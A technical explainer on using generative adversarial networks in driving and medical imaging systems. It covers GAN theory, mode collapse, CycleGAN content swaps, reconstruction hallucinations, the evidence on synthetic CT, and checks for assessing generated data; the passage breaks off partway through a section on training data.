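# Generative adversarial networks in safety-critical systems: perception, generated data and assurance

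## What a GAN is and where it enters a safety-critical system

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other so that one learns to produce data resembling a real dataset. The generator turns random numbers into an output, most often an image. The discriminator receives both real and generated items and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to make these estimates more accurate, and the generator's parameters to make them less accurate. If training goes well, the generator eventually produces new outputs that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real data.

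Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and tried it on handwritten digits, faces and small colour photographs. Five years later, in *Yes, we GAN*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) at the car-parts supplier Valeo surveyed its uses in automated driving. The main one was image translation, such as making simulated images look realistic or changing the light and weather in a scene. GANs are attractive here because a driving system has to cope with situations that nobody can record in full. Makers of trains, aircraft and medical devices face similar shortages of data. Once a generator fills the gap, its output becomes part of the reason for believing that a machine is safe, so it matters what the training procedure guarantees about that output.

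### The training objective

Let $G(z)$ be the generator's output for a random vector $z$, and $D(x)$ the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Real data follow a distribution $p_{\text{real}}$, and the generator's outputs follow a distribution $p_{\text{gen}}$. Goodfellow and colleagues set the two networks this problem:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

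The first term is high when the discriminator gives real items probabilities near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated items probabilities near 0. The two networks train in turn. The discriminator takes one or more small steps that raise $V$ on a batch of real and generated items (one step in the original experiments), and then the generator takes a step that lowers $V$. The objective never compares a generated image with a particular real one, so the generator learns about the real data only through the discriminator's gradient. This gradient is weak early in training, because the discriminator rejects the generator's crude first outputs with near certainty and $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat there. The usual remedy is to have the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point and gives a stronger gradient early on.

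What does the game achieve if both sides play it perfectly? Hold the generator fixed and look for the best discriminator. At each point $x$ the quantity to maximise is $p_{\text{real}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$. An expression of the form $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ has its maximum at $y = a/(a+b)$, so

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

Where real images are three times as dense as generated ones, the best possible discriminator returns 0.75; where the densities agree, it returns 0.5. Putting $D^*$ back into $V$ gives

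$$V(D^*, G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{real}} \,\|\, p_{\text{gen}})$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the mean of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for each distribution relative to their average $m$. Each is the expected value, under that distribution, of the logarithm of the distribution's ratio to $m$. The JSD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it never exceeds $\log 2$. Against an optimal discriminator, the generator therefore minimises the JSD, and it reaches the minimum only by reproducing the real distribution exactly.

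The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and that the generator's distribution can change freely. Neither condition holds for real networks, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged. If the discriminator falls short of the optimum, the generator minimises only a lower bound on the divergence and therefore, according to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), may not be moving in the right direction at all. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats the minimax form as interesting mainly because it is easy to analyse theoretically. A safety argument should therefore not cite the theorem as if it held for any particular trained generator.

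### Plausibility without probability

Two features of the objective matter for assurance even if training goes smoothly. First, it rewards plausible output, because the generator's loss falls whenever the discriminator rates an image as more likely to be real. $V$ does not measure whether the image depicts a scene that existed, or whether a pedestrian in it is where the accompanying label places her. If the discriminator is insensitive to a small detail, such as which lamp of a distant traffic light is lit, getting that detail wrong does not raise the generator's loss, though a car's software may depend on it.

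A standard GAN produces samples but not their probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues listed the lack of an explicit $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ among the method's main disadvantages. To score their own generators, they had to estimate likelihood by placing a smooth bump of probability around each sample, a method they admitted was rather noisy and poor in high dimensions. An engineer who finds that a detector fails on a generated image therefore cannot look up how often such an image should occur. Even if a density were available, it would describe the generator's output, and the engineer would still have to show that it matched real road conditions.

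### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is a training failure in which the generator produces only part of the variety in the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues described it in the first GAN paper. If the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, it can map many different random vectors to the same output. Complete collapse is easy to notice because the generator keeps returning the same image. Partial collapse is a greater safety concern because a generator of street scenes may produce thousands of convincing images but never a cyclist after dark, and nobody could detect the omission by looking at any single image.

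The GAN objective penalises this only weakly. Suppose 1% of the real images show snow, and the generator reproduces the other 99% in perfect proportion but never produces snow. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then about 0.0035, or half a percent of its maximum of 0.693. Maximum likelihood, the classical way to fit a model, would penalise the same omission without limit, because the model gives zero probability to something that happens. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out that a GAN's generator does not maximise likelihood. The ideal solution still includes snow, but the penalty for omitting a condition is small, and smallest for the rare conditions that a safety engineer cares most about.

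Researchers have changed the loss to counter this. The Wasserstein GAN replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a distance based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its discriminator can train to optimality and still give the generator a usable gradient, which according to Uřičář and colleagues helps to prevent collapse. A relativistic loss scores each generated item against a real one, and *GAS* (2025) says this design is meant to discourage the generator from dropping modes. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, added a gradient penalty to such a loss and proved local convergence, meaning that training settles if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. This is progress on stability, but somebody still has to measure whether a given generator covers snow.

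### Conditional GANs and image translation

A plain GAN gives the user no control over what appears in its output. In a conditional GAN, the generator also receives a condition that the output must match, such as a class label, a map of objects, a vehicle's position, or another image. When the condition is an image, the task is image translation, for instance turning a daytime image into a nighttime one.

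Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, built the standard method for the case in which each input $x$ comes with its correct output $y$. Their system, pix2pix, shows the discriminator both the input and the candidate output, so that a realistic image of the wrong scene can be rejected, and adds a term that pulls each output towards its known counterpart:

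$$\min_G \max_D \; V_{\text{pair}}(D,G) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|y - G(x,z)\|_1$$

Here $V_{\text{pair}}$ is the earlier objective $V$ applied to pairs of images instead of single images, so $D(x,y)$ replaces $D(x)$ and $D(x,G(x,z))$ replaces $D(G(z))$. The last term is the average absolute difference between pixels, with a weight $\lambda$ of 100 in the paper's tests. Used alone, this term produces blurred images, because averaging many possible sharp images keeps the expected pixel error low. The adversarial term makes the images sharper.

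The pix2pix experiments show how much it matters that the discriminator receives the input as well as the output. The generator produced street photographs from label maps, in which every pixel carries a class such as road or car. A segmentation network, which assigns a class to each pixel, then labelled the photographs, and the score was how often its label matched the original. With only an adversarial loss and a discriminator that did not receive the label map, the score was 22%, and the generator had collapsed to nearly the same picture for every input. Giving the discriminator the map raised the score to 57%, and adding the pixel term to the loss raised it to 66%. Real photographs scored 80%. The generator's output also hardly changed when the random input did, so a pix2pix model that turns day into night gives, in effect, only one night version of each daytime image, although a real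 street can look many different ways at night.

Matched pairs are scarce in driving, since no two drives down a street meet the same traffic. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, removed the need for them. Their method, CycleGAN, takes two unmatched collections, say day images $X$ and night images $Y$, and trains a generator $G$ from $X$ to $Y$ and another, $F$, from $Y$ to $X$, each with its own discriminator. Adversarial losses alone would not do. They require only that the outputs, taken together, look like the target collection, and a large enough network could meet that requirement by assigning the night images to the day images in any order whatever. So Zhu and colleagues added a cycle loss, which penalises any difference between an image and its round trip through both generators:

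$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$$

The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}$, with $\lambda = 10$. A model trained without the cycle loss to turn street photographs into label maps produced the same map for every photograph.

The cycle loss narrows the choice of mappings but does not ensure that they preserve meaning. In the same task, the full model sometimes swapped the labels for tree and building. A consistent swap does not increase the cycle loss, because the return generator can reverse it. For the same reason, the method often turned paintings of daytime into photographs of sunset, a change that satisfies both losses. In driving, one generator could turn a pedestrian into a post in the night image, and the other could restore the pedestrian if the night image kept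 enough of a trace. Gaps in the training data also cause errors. A model for turning horses into zebras failed on a horse with a rider because it had seen no ridden animals in training. Training without pairs also reduces accuracy. CycleGAN's label maps were right for 58% of pixels, compared with 85% for pix2pix, which used paired data.

### GANs beside diffusion models in 2026

GANs no longer lead image generation. A diffusion model trains on real images with added noise and learns to predict the noise, which is ordinary regression with no opposing network. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Flow matching, a close relative, learns the direction of travel along straighter paths from noise to data, so it needs fewer steps. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that diffusion models train stably at a scale that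 was hard to reach with GANs. They still recommend GANs where single-pass generation and fine control over the output matter more than following a text prompt. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) and *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) give similar assessments, though the latter tries to make GANs competitive again. Speed matters in a vehicle because a camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves only 33 milliseconds for each frame.

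Research on testing has moved the same way. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found 91 studies up to mid-2025; 33 used large language models, 28 used diffusion models and 16 used GANs. None published before 2023 used a diffusion model. Much of the evidence on GANs in driving is therefore some years old, and a team starting today may well choose another generator.

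Training a diffusion model may still involve a discriminator. The first latent diffusion models, which generate in a compressed space and then decode the result into pixels, trained their decoder partly with an adversarial loss. *GAS* uses one to tune the solver that carries out a diffusion model's steps. Adversarial losses are most common in distillation, which compresses a many-step diffusion model into a generator that needs one step or a few. They have usually been secondary to another objective there, but *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) trains with an adversarial loss alone. Its one-step generator, which started from the open text-to-image model SDXL, beat the original many-step model on a standard measure of image quality.

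In *ROAD*, the discriminator receives a random mixture of features that a frozen vision network extracts from each image. With the mixing held fixed, image quality at first improved and later declined, yet the discriminator still separated real from generated images by a wide margin. When Li and colleagues substituted a new random mixing, the margin fell from about 5 to about 0. The discriminator's apparent skill depended on the particular mixing it had trained on with that generator, so a strong or steady discriminator score is not evidence that a generator is good.

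Replacing a GAN with a diffusion model avoids the instability of adversarial training, but the generated data can still misrepresent the real world. Wu and colleagues observe that current models produce photorealistic scenes that break physical rules, and they consider a driving video that ignores the steering command worse than useless as training data.

### Safety case, operational design domain and distribution shift

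A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless shuttle, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on its route between a railway station and a campus. A lower claim is that the shuttle stops for pedestrians, and a still lower one is that its perception system (the software that turns sensor data into statements about the world) detects a pedestrian at 40 metres in some required share of cases. A test directly supports only the lowest claim. Each step up from there is an inference that a reviewer can challenge.

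All of these claims hold within an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. The shuttle's might be its fixed route, at speeds up to 25 km/h, day or night, in rain but not in snow. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how testing now centres on representative and dangerous scenarios within this domain, after a 2016 calculation showed that proving safety by mileage alone would take an impractical amount of driving. The domain also determines which images a generator should produce. The case for the shuttle's safety would be incomplete without images of rain at night, but images of snow would add nothing to it.

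Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. If the town replaces the orange street lamps along the route with white ones, every night image changes, even though the shuttle is still within its operational design domain. A written domain cannot list every image property that a neural network might depend on, so the data can change while the system stays inside the domain.

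### Five roles for a GAN in a safety argument

A GAN may alter sensor data while the machine is running. For example, it can remove rain from a camera image or translate one sensor's output into another's. Isola and colleagues trained pix2pix to turn thermal images into colour photographs, which might let a detector built for colour images work in the dark. The claim that the altered image keeps every object that matters in the scene and adds none then depends on the generator. If the generator removes or invents such an object, the error is called a hallucination, and it can affect braking within a fraction of a second.

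Producing training data is the older and more common use. *Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods* (Haghighi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes several projects that used CycleGAN to make simulated camera images or laser scans resemble real recordings. The simulator labels the data automatically. The safety argument then depends on the claims that the translation left each labelled object in place and recognisable, and that a system trained on the results performs well in the real conditions they imitate. A team with enough real recordings of those conditions can test the second claim directly and rely much less on the generator.

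Test data differ because the generated image is itself the evidence. Some of the studies that Song and colleagues collected used GANs to change the weather in existing scenes. Another, SurfelGAN, turned rough three-dimensional reconstructions of recorded streets into camera images from new viewpoints. Testing on such images assumes that a system that passes on them would also pass on real ones, and where that assumption is wrong, the result is false confidence. The opposite error, failing a system that would pass on real images, wastes engineering time but does not by itself put an unsafe vehicle on the road.

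In a formal proof, the generator can act as a camera surrogate. There is no ready mathematical description of how a runway or a lane looks to a camera from every position, and without one, a proof about a vehicle that steers by images has no starting point. A conditional GAN can provide that description by turning the vehicle's position and a few random numbers into an image. The generator and the perception network together form one function from position to estimated position, and an analysis tool can try to bound its errors. The proof covers the real vehicle only if, for each position, the generator can produce every image the real camera might capture there, or one close enough to have the same effect.

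The last role is detecting unusual inputs, so that the system can slow down or hand over control when it meets something unlike its training data. A standard GAN does not provide a probability for an input, so designers use substitutes, such as the discriminator's score or the difference between the input and the nearest image that the generator can produce. The system relies on these substitutes to flag inputs on which perception would fail. Theory gives little reason to expect this of the discriminator's score. At the ideal end of training, the score is 0.5 for every real image, common or rare. For an image that neither the real data nor the generator would ever contain, the formula for $D^*$ gives 0/0, so the training objective does not constrain the score on the unfamiliar inputs that the detector is meant to catch.

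## Judging a GAN that alters sensor data in operation

When a generator alters sensor data that will be used to make a decision, its output has to be right about the particular scene or patient being sensed. The generator may remove rain or haze from a camera image, convert a night image to a daytime one, sharpen a blurred picture, reconstruct an MRI scan from fewer measurements, or synthesise a CT image from an MRI scan. A single bad image in operation can hide a pedestrian or misdirect a radiation beam, whereas one among thousands in a training set does little harm.

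### GANs in products and in research

The clearest public evidence of a GAN in a safety-critical product comes from radiotherapy. Planning software computes the radiation dose from the electron density of the patient's tissue, which a CT scan reveals but an MRI scan does not. MRI shows tumours and organs more clearly, so many patients have both scans, and lining up the two introduces errors. Software can instead generate a CT-like image, called a synthetic CT, from the MRI scan, so the hospital can omit the real CT.

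Siemens Healthineers' *MReadings* (2022) describes how the company's product makes a synthetic CT. A first network labels each point of the MRI scan as background, bone or soft tissue. The generator of a conditional GAN then receives these labels together with two MRI images and produces values in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT scale on which air is −1000 and water 0. Siemens trained the system on 6,486 matched pairs of brain images and 9,059 of the pelvis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the software in July 2021. The clearance documents, which Innolitics (2021) republishes, describe the new component only as a deep-learning algorithm, although Siemens's article identifies the GAN. The version the FDA cleared in March 2026 still generates synthetic CTs, according to Innolitics (2026).

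*Comparison of four synthetic CT generators for brain and prostate MR-only workflow* (Autret, Guillerminet and colleagues, 2023) reports that a competing product from the French company TheraPanacea also uses GANs, trained with cycle consistency. The Swedish company Spectronic Medical sells MRI Planner for the same purpose, but the paper describes its method only as deep learning. For software that sharpens MRI scans or strengthens their contrast, the records in Innolitics' *SubtleHD* (2025) and *AiMIFY* mention convolutional neural networks, the standard type of network for images. This leaves open whether a GAN is involved, because a GAN's generator is usually a convolutional network too, and the discriminator is not used after training. An assessor who needs to know should ask the supplier which loss it used in training.

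Using GANs to remove rain or haze from a vehicle's camera images, or to make night images look like day, is still a research use. A supplier who offers either for a production vehicle should be able to show a document as specific as Siemens's.

### What the measurement leaves open

All of these systems try to recover something that the sensor recorded incompletely. Let $x$ be the true image, $A$ the process by which the sensor turns it into data, and $y$ the data. Leaving noise aside for the moment,

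$$y = Ax, \qquad x = x_{\text{meas}} + x_{\text{null}}, \qquad A\,x_{\text{null}} = 0$$

The data $y$ determine $x_{\text{meas}}$ but contain no information about $x_{\text{null}}$, because changing $x_{\text{null}}$ leaves $y$ unchanged. The software has to fill in $x_{\text{null}}$ from its prior, the regularities of typical images that it learned in training. For instance, an MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies line by line, and a scan accelerated fourfold skips three quarters of the lines. Several receiver coils, each recording from a different position around the patient, recover some of the missing information, and the prior supplies the rest.

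A hallucination is false but realistic content supplied by the prior. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) separates this from blur and small pixel errors, which lower quality without inventing anything. It also distinguishes artifacts that a viewer can often spot from plausible details that can be found to be false only by comparing the image with the truth. The plausible details are harder for assurance to deal with. A safety case must also count cases where the software has replaced a real object with ordinary background.

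A sensor with two pixels shows the difficulty. Suppose each pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 10 and the sensor reports only the average, which is 5. The true values could be any pair that sums to 10, from (0, 10) to (10, 0). An answer of (5, 5) is wrong by at most 7.1, the distance to either end of that range. If real scenes have sharp edges at this spot, a discriminator will reject (5, 5) as unrealistically blurred and push the generator towards one of the ends, which doubles the worst-case error to 14.1.

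Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, turn this observation into a bound that holds for every method. Collect all the realistic images that could have produced a measurement, allowing for noise, and take the two that lie furthest apart, $x$ and $x'$. For any reconstruction $z$,

$$\|x - x'\| \le \|x - z\| + \|z - x'\|$$

so $z$ is wrong by at least half the distance between them if the less favourable one is the truth. No network, however well trained, can do better. Iagaru and colleagues also proved that, when reconstructions are realistic and agree with the data, a false detail can enter only if it is almost invisible in the measurement. That is partly reassuring, since a strong sensor signal limits what such a system can invent.

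Their experiment with handwritten digits separates the effect of the measurement from the effect of the network. They trained the same network to enlarge small images of digits at three noise levels. Without noise, it produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images, even though they had left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of training. With noise it hallucinated, and did so more at the higher level. The noise was slight compared with a whole image but about as large as the difference between the most similar pairs of small images, so the data no longer determined which digit the image showed.

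Image reconstruction models can hallucinate even when they are trained without a discriminator. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes the second fastMRI challenge, in which eight groups reconstructed brain images from a quarter or an eighth of the usual data. Six radiologists compared the finalists' images with the full scans. One reconstruction from a quarter of the data contained a false blood vessel, possibly because of nearby surgical staples, and one from an eighth contained a bright line that resembled a cleft of fluid. Some models turned an abnormality into what looked like a normal fold or vessel. All five finalist teams had trained their models on pixel error, structural similarity (a score of local agreement with a reference image) or both, and none had used an adversarial loss.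 The hallucinated images had high structural similarity scores, so the measure used to select the finalists did not reveal these errors.

The problem persists in products. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, Siemens software for faster MRI, which found good or fair quality in 94.5% of accelerated sequences and newly introduced artifacts in 84.8%. "Artifact" covers more than false anatomy, so 84.8% is not a hallucination rate. In two patients, however, new spots in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, and only the patients' other MRI sequences ruled it out. It is unclear from the quoted findings whether the software is a GAN.

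### Processing cannot add information about the scene

Suppose a pedestrian in a black coat leaves exactly the same raw image as an empty road. A generator that receives that image produces the same output, or the same range of outputs, in both cases. If it draws a pedestrian, it also draws one on the empty road. Information theory states the general rule as the data-processing inequality: if $S$ is the scene, $Y$ the raw data and $Z$ the processed image, then

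$$I(S;Z) \le I(S;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds for any processing that has no other access to the scene.

Processing can still help a detector. If the pedestrian's coat is two grey levels brighter than the road, the raw image contains the pedestrian, but a detector trained on daytime images may ignore such a faint contrast. Stretching the contrast puts the same information in a form the detector can use. Retraining the detector on raw night images might help as much, without the risk that a generator redraws the scene. A supplier who claims that translation improves detection should therefore compare the results with those of a retrained detector on raw images, as well as those of the original detector.

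### Why unpaired translation changes content

Collections without matched pairs bring a further problem, because even a generator that meets its training objective perfectly may have learned the wrong translation. Let $G$ turn night images into day images and $F$ turn them back, as in CycleGAN, and suppose both work perfectly. Now take any reversible change $T$ that rearranges day images among themselves but leaves the collection as a whole looking the same. Exchanging red and green traffic lights would be one, if the two were equally common and nothing else in the images depended on the colour. Define a new pair of generators:

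$$G' = T \circ G, \qquad F' = F \circ T^{-1}$$

The outputs of $G'$ still match the day collection, and those of $F'$ still match the night collection, because $T$ does not alter the day collection's overall make-up. The round trip also succeeds in both directions. For example, $F'(G'(x)) = F(T^{-1}(T(G(x)))) = F(G(x)) = x$. The faithful translator and the one that swaps the lights therefore have identical losses, which is how the exchange of trees and buildings in Zhu and colleagues' work could go unpenalised. In practice, CycleGAN works as often as it does because networks tend to learn translations that change little.

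When the two collections differ in content, the objective even rewards a false translation. Suppose 20% of the source scans contain a tumour and 40% of the target scans do, perhaps because the target scans come from a cancer hospital. A faithful generator produces tumours in 20% of its outputs. If the discriminator uses only the presence or absence of a tumour, the best one rates a tumour image as real with probability 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20) = 0.67 and a healthy one with probability 0.60/(0.60 + 0.80) = 0.43. Adding a tumour to a healthy scan therefore raises this probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.024 for the faithful generator and falls to zero when 40% of the outputs contain a tumour. To reach 40% from 100 source scans, the generator must add tumours to the scans of at least 20 of the 80 healthy patients, so at least half of the tumours in its output are false. With the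 percentages reversed, it must remove at least half of the real tumours.

The cycle loss is a weak defence against this because the return generator can restore the healthy scan from a hidden trace of it. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, reports that CycleGAN has learned to hide source features in its output. So a low cycle loss is poor evidence that the visible content survived.

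Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated the effect in what they called a caricature. They translated one type of MRI contrast (FLAIR) into another (T1), using simulated brain slices, half of which contained tumours. They trained CycleGAN with 11 different shares of tumours in the target collection, from 0% to 100%, while keeping the source collection fixed. They also trained a conditional GAN and a plain pixel-error model on matched pairs at the same 11 proportions, for 33 models in all. They then used a separate classifier to detect tumours in the translations of 300 unseen slices.

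With CycleGAN, the share of outputs that the classifier called tumours rose with the share of tumour images in the target collection. The model trained only on healthy targets removed tumours, and the one trained only on tumours added them. The conditional GAN gave steadier classifications, though its pixel error varied with the mix. The pixel-error model was the least affected but failed on tumours when it had seen none in training. The classifier was only 80% accurate and the slices were simulated, so the experiment shows the direction of the bias but not how often it would occur in a hospital. It probably understates the bias in one respect, because in some examples the classifier was right for all 33 models even though the tumour visibly shrank at one end of the range of training mixes and grew at the other.

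Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly, but they did not object to using such images to train other models. Balancing the two image collections removes the training reward for adding false tumours, but developers can balance only the features they have counted, which excludes any disease that the labels do not record.

### What the evidence on synthetic CT covers

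Synthetic CT avoids part of this danger because the oncologist outlines the tumour on the original MRI scan. Hospitals use the synthetic image to compute the dose and position the patient. Siemens also trained on matched pairs of MRI and CT scans. An error in the synthetic image can still shift the dose, so the relevant test is to compute the same treatment plan on a real and a synthetic CT and compare the results. For seven prostate patients, Siemens reports a mean dose difference of −0.21% in the target region.

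Autret and colleagues ran a larger comparison of four commercial generators, with 42 brain and 52 pelvis patients. An older method, which assigns densities by tissue class, underestimated skull density by 381 HU on average. The Siemens and TheraPanacea GANs underestimated it by 63 and 72 HU. All four generators had median dose errors below 2%, and Autret and colleagues judged them fit for clinical use. Generators with large density errors did not have large dose errors, so a team cannot rank generators for safety by image accuracy alone.

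Percentage errors in dose also depend on which dose is the denominator. For TheraPanacea, errors in the mean dose to the femoral heads ranged from −15.2% to 9.6% of the dose computed on the real CT, but only from −1.4% to 1.5% of the prescribed dose. The smaller range describes the clinical effect better, while the larger one shows how far off the generator can be in a region that receives little radiation. The study also excluded six patients whose implants disturbed the MRI signal, so its results do not apply to such patients.

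In *Synthetic CT artifacts in MR‐only brain radiotherapy*, Lee, Ayan and colleagues (2026) tested Siemens's older atlas algorithm, which classifies tissue using a map of normal anatomy. Of 25 synthetic CTs, 16 contained errors where bone, air and soft tissue meet, including sinuses filled with bone. In two of the five patients who had had surgery, the algorithm showed surgical mesh as bone and the neighbouring bone as air. In another case, where a receiver coil was badly placed, the MRI scan looked acceptable but the synthetic CT showed parts of the skin and skull as air.

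These rates do not apply to the GAN. It needs fewer MRI sequences, so Lee and colleagues expect patient movement between sequences to affect it less. One cause still applies, because bone and air both look dark in MRI whatever algorithm processes the scan. The measurement therefore leaves much of the difference between bone and air undetermined.

Some departures from the scan are intended. Spectronic's generator is designed to fill the rectum, because a pocket of gas on the day of the scan will probably have moved by the day of treatment. The safety case should list such changes so that a reviewer can tell them from hallucinations.

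### A procedure for the assessor

There is no agreed test for these GANs. *Challenges and opportunities in the development and clinical implementation of artificial intelligence* (Villegas, Dal Bello and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from a European radiotherapy workshop, reports no consensus on how hospitals should accept and monitor synthetic CT. The checks below suit both medical and driving systems, but each misses some problems that another has to detect.

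The assessor should test the whole chain on real data by scoring the final decision, such as the computed dose or the detected pedestrians, against an independent reference like a same-day CT or a surveyed test track. Image scores can't replace this test: Villegas and colleagues warn that the mean absolute error can average out large errors in a small volume such as bone.

A test on real data still misses any case the sample lacks. If no pedestrian disappears in 300 independent encounters, the true rate of disappearance could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, and consecutive frames from one drive are not independent. The reference data can also be wrong. Asher and colleagues (2025) evaluated a CycleGAN for a combined MRI and treatment machine. Its synthetic CTs matched the air bubble positions in the MRI scan better than the real CTs did, even after software had warped the real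 CTs to fit.

The evaluation should run the same detector on the raw and processed images, and also test a detector retrained on raw images. This shows whether the generator improves detection, but it doesn't reveal objects that every version misses. Synthetic CT has to be compared with a real CT or a simpler conversion method, because the planning software cannot compute a dose from the unprocessed MRI.

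**Added and removed objects should be counted separately.** If a test set contains 200 pedestrians, a detector might find 150 of them in the raw night images and 165 after the GAN translates the images. The gain of 15 may consist of 25 new detections and 10 losses. The car would have detected those 10 people without the GAN, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show that they were lost. False pedestrians need their own count because they cause needless braking. These counts cover only labelled classes, and they don't show when an object remains in the image but changes size or position.

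**Enforce consistency with the measurement.** Where $A$ is known, software can pass the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ back through it and compare the result with the recorded data. It can also correct any disagreement:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + A^{+}(y - A\hat{x})$$

Here $A^{+}$, the pseudoinverse, turns the data back into the measured part of the image. For a camera with raindrops on the lens, the correction restores every pixel that the drops did not cover. If the data are noisy, the software should let the image differ from the data by about the size of the noise, or it will copy the noise into the image.

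The correction does not change $x_{\text{null}}$. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) makes the same division and finds that a consistency constraint can correct errors in the measured part but not errors that the prior introduces in the rest. The fastMRI results support this. Radiologists still found false vessels, although most of the leading models included a data-consistency term.

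Iagaru and colleagues offer a way to check whether a suspicious detail lies in the unmeasured part of a reconstruction. The user takes a realistic replacement from another image, such as healthy tissue to put where the reconstruction shows a cyst. Software removes the component of the change that would alter the measurement and pastes the remainder into the reconstruction. If the result looks realistic and the cyst has gone, both versions fit the measurement equally well and nobody should rely on the cyst. If the cyst persists or the image looks wrong, the measurement supports the cyst. The method needs a known, linear $A$, and it tests only the details that the user thinks to check. Their automatic alternative searches a dataset for different images with matching measurements. It rarely found any in the fastMRI data, and it can underestimate the possible error.

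Other tools estimate where a reconstruction is doubtful. One approach generates many reconstructions of the same data and marks the places where they differ as uncertain, but it misses any mistake the generator makes every time. *CHEM* (2025) looks for errors in patterns of several sizes instead of single pixels, which may make it better at detecting compact false structures. Its output is a statistical estimate, so it can help a reviewer decide where to look but cannot establish that an individual image is free of errors.

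This consistency checking doesn't work for synthetic CT or night-to-day translation, because no formula turns a CT image into the MRI scan that the machine would have recorded, or a daytime street into its exact night image. According to *Brain MR‐only workflow in clinical practice*, hospitals mostly inspect synthetic CTs by eye, since in routine use there is no real CT of the patient to compare with. The paper also describes checking one generator against another that works from MRI. Disagreement between them is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because both may confuse bone with air in the same place, as both materials look dark on MRI. If an X-ray scan was taken to position the patient for treatment, a synthetic CT made from that scan is a more independent check.

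**The raw signal should stay available.** A vehicle can run a second detector on the unprocessed image and brake if either detector reports a pedestrian. This protects against a generator that erases people, but it causes more false alarms and does not help when the raw image does not show a person clearly enough. In a hospital, radiologists can check a doubtful structure against the original scans, and investigators can use them for comparison if someone has deliberately altered an image. Users also need to know that an image is synthetic. Siemens's software labels its synthetic images "CT" in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, so that planning systems and treatment machines will accept them. A later user cannot tell from that label alone that a generator made the image, so the hospital has to record its origin in some other way.

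## Producing training data with a GAN and checking that it helps

A GAN that only supplies training images does not process the data a deployed system senses. Its mistakes can affect driving or medical care only through the perception network trained on those images, and developers can test that network on real data before anyone depends on it. This makes augmentation, which means enlarging a training set with altered or generated examples, the easiest of a GAN's roles to check. However, several published gains from augmentation are based on weak comparisons.

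### From a gap in the data to a trained generator

The first step is to identify what the real data lack. *Generative Semantic Domain Adaptation for Perception in Autonomous Driving* reports that BDD, a large public set of driving images, has 37,344 training images in clear weather, 5,549 in snow and 130 in fog. A low count does not prove that the detector does badly in that condition, so the team should measure the detector's errors on real images and describe the gap in terms of those errors, for instance as missed pedestrians beyond 30 metres on wet nights. The team should also look at the labelled images themselves, because many of the "snowy" images in BDD look much like the clear ones, and a generator trained on them may learn very little about snow.

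Generating data to fill gaps in a training set does not guarantee a better result than generating it at random. In *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026) used a diffusion model to repaint selected objects in place in 200 labelled real images from each of six datasets. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Picking the objects at random raised mAP on the validation images by 2.9 points on average. Favouring under-represented sizes, shapes and positions raised it by 2.4 points, and the gain fell to 1.0 point when the selection also favoured the detector's weak classes.

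The next step is to choose the condition, which should control the missing property without changing whatever the labels describe. For night pedestrians, the condition could be a daytime image plus a time-of-day setting. In *Attribute-Controlled Traffic Data Augmentation Using Conditional Generative Models*, Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues trained such a generator on image crops that included 54,563 cars by day and 19,178 by night, then generated a counterpart of each car at the other time of day. They did not test whether the generated images improved a detector.

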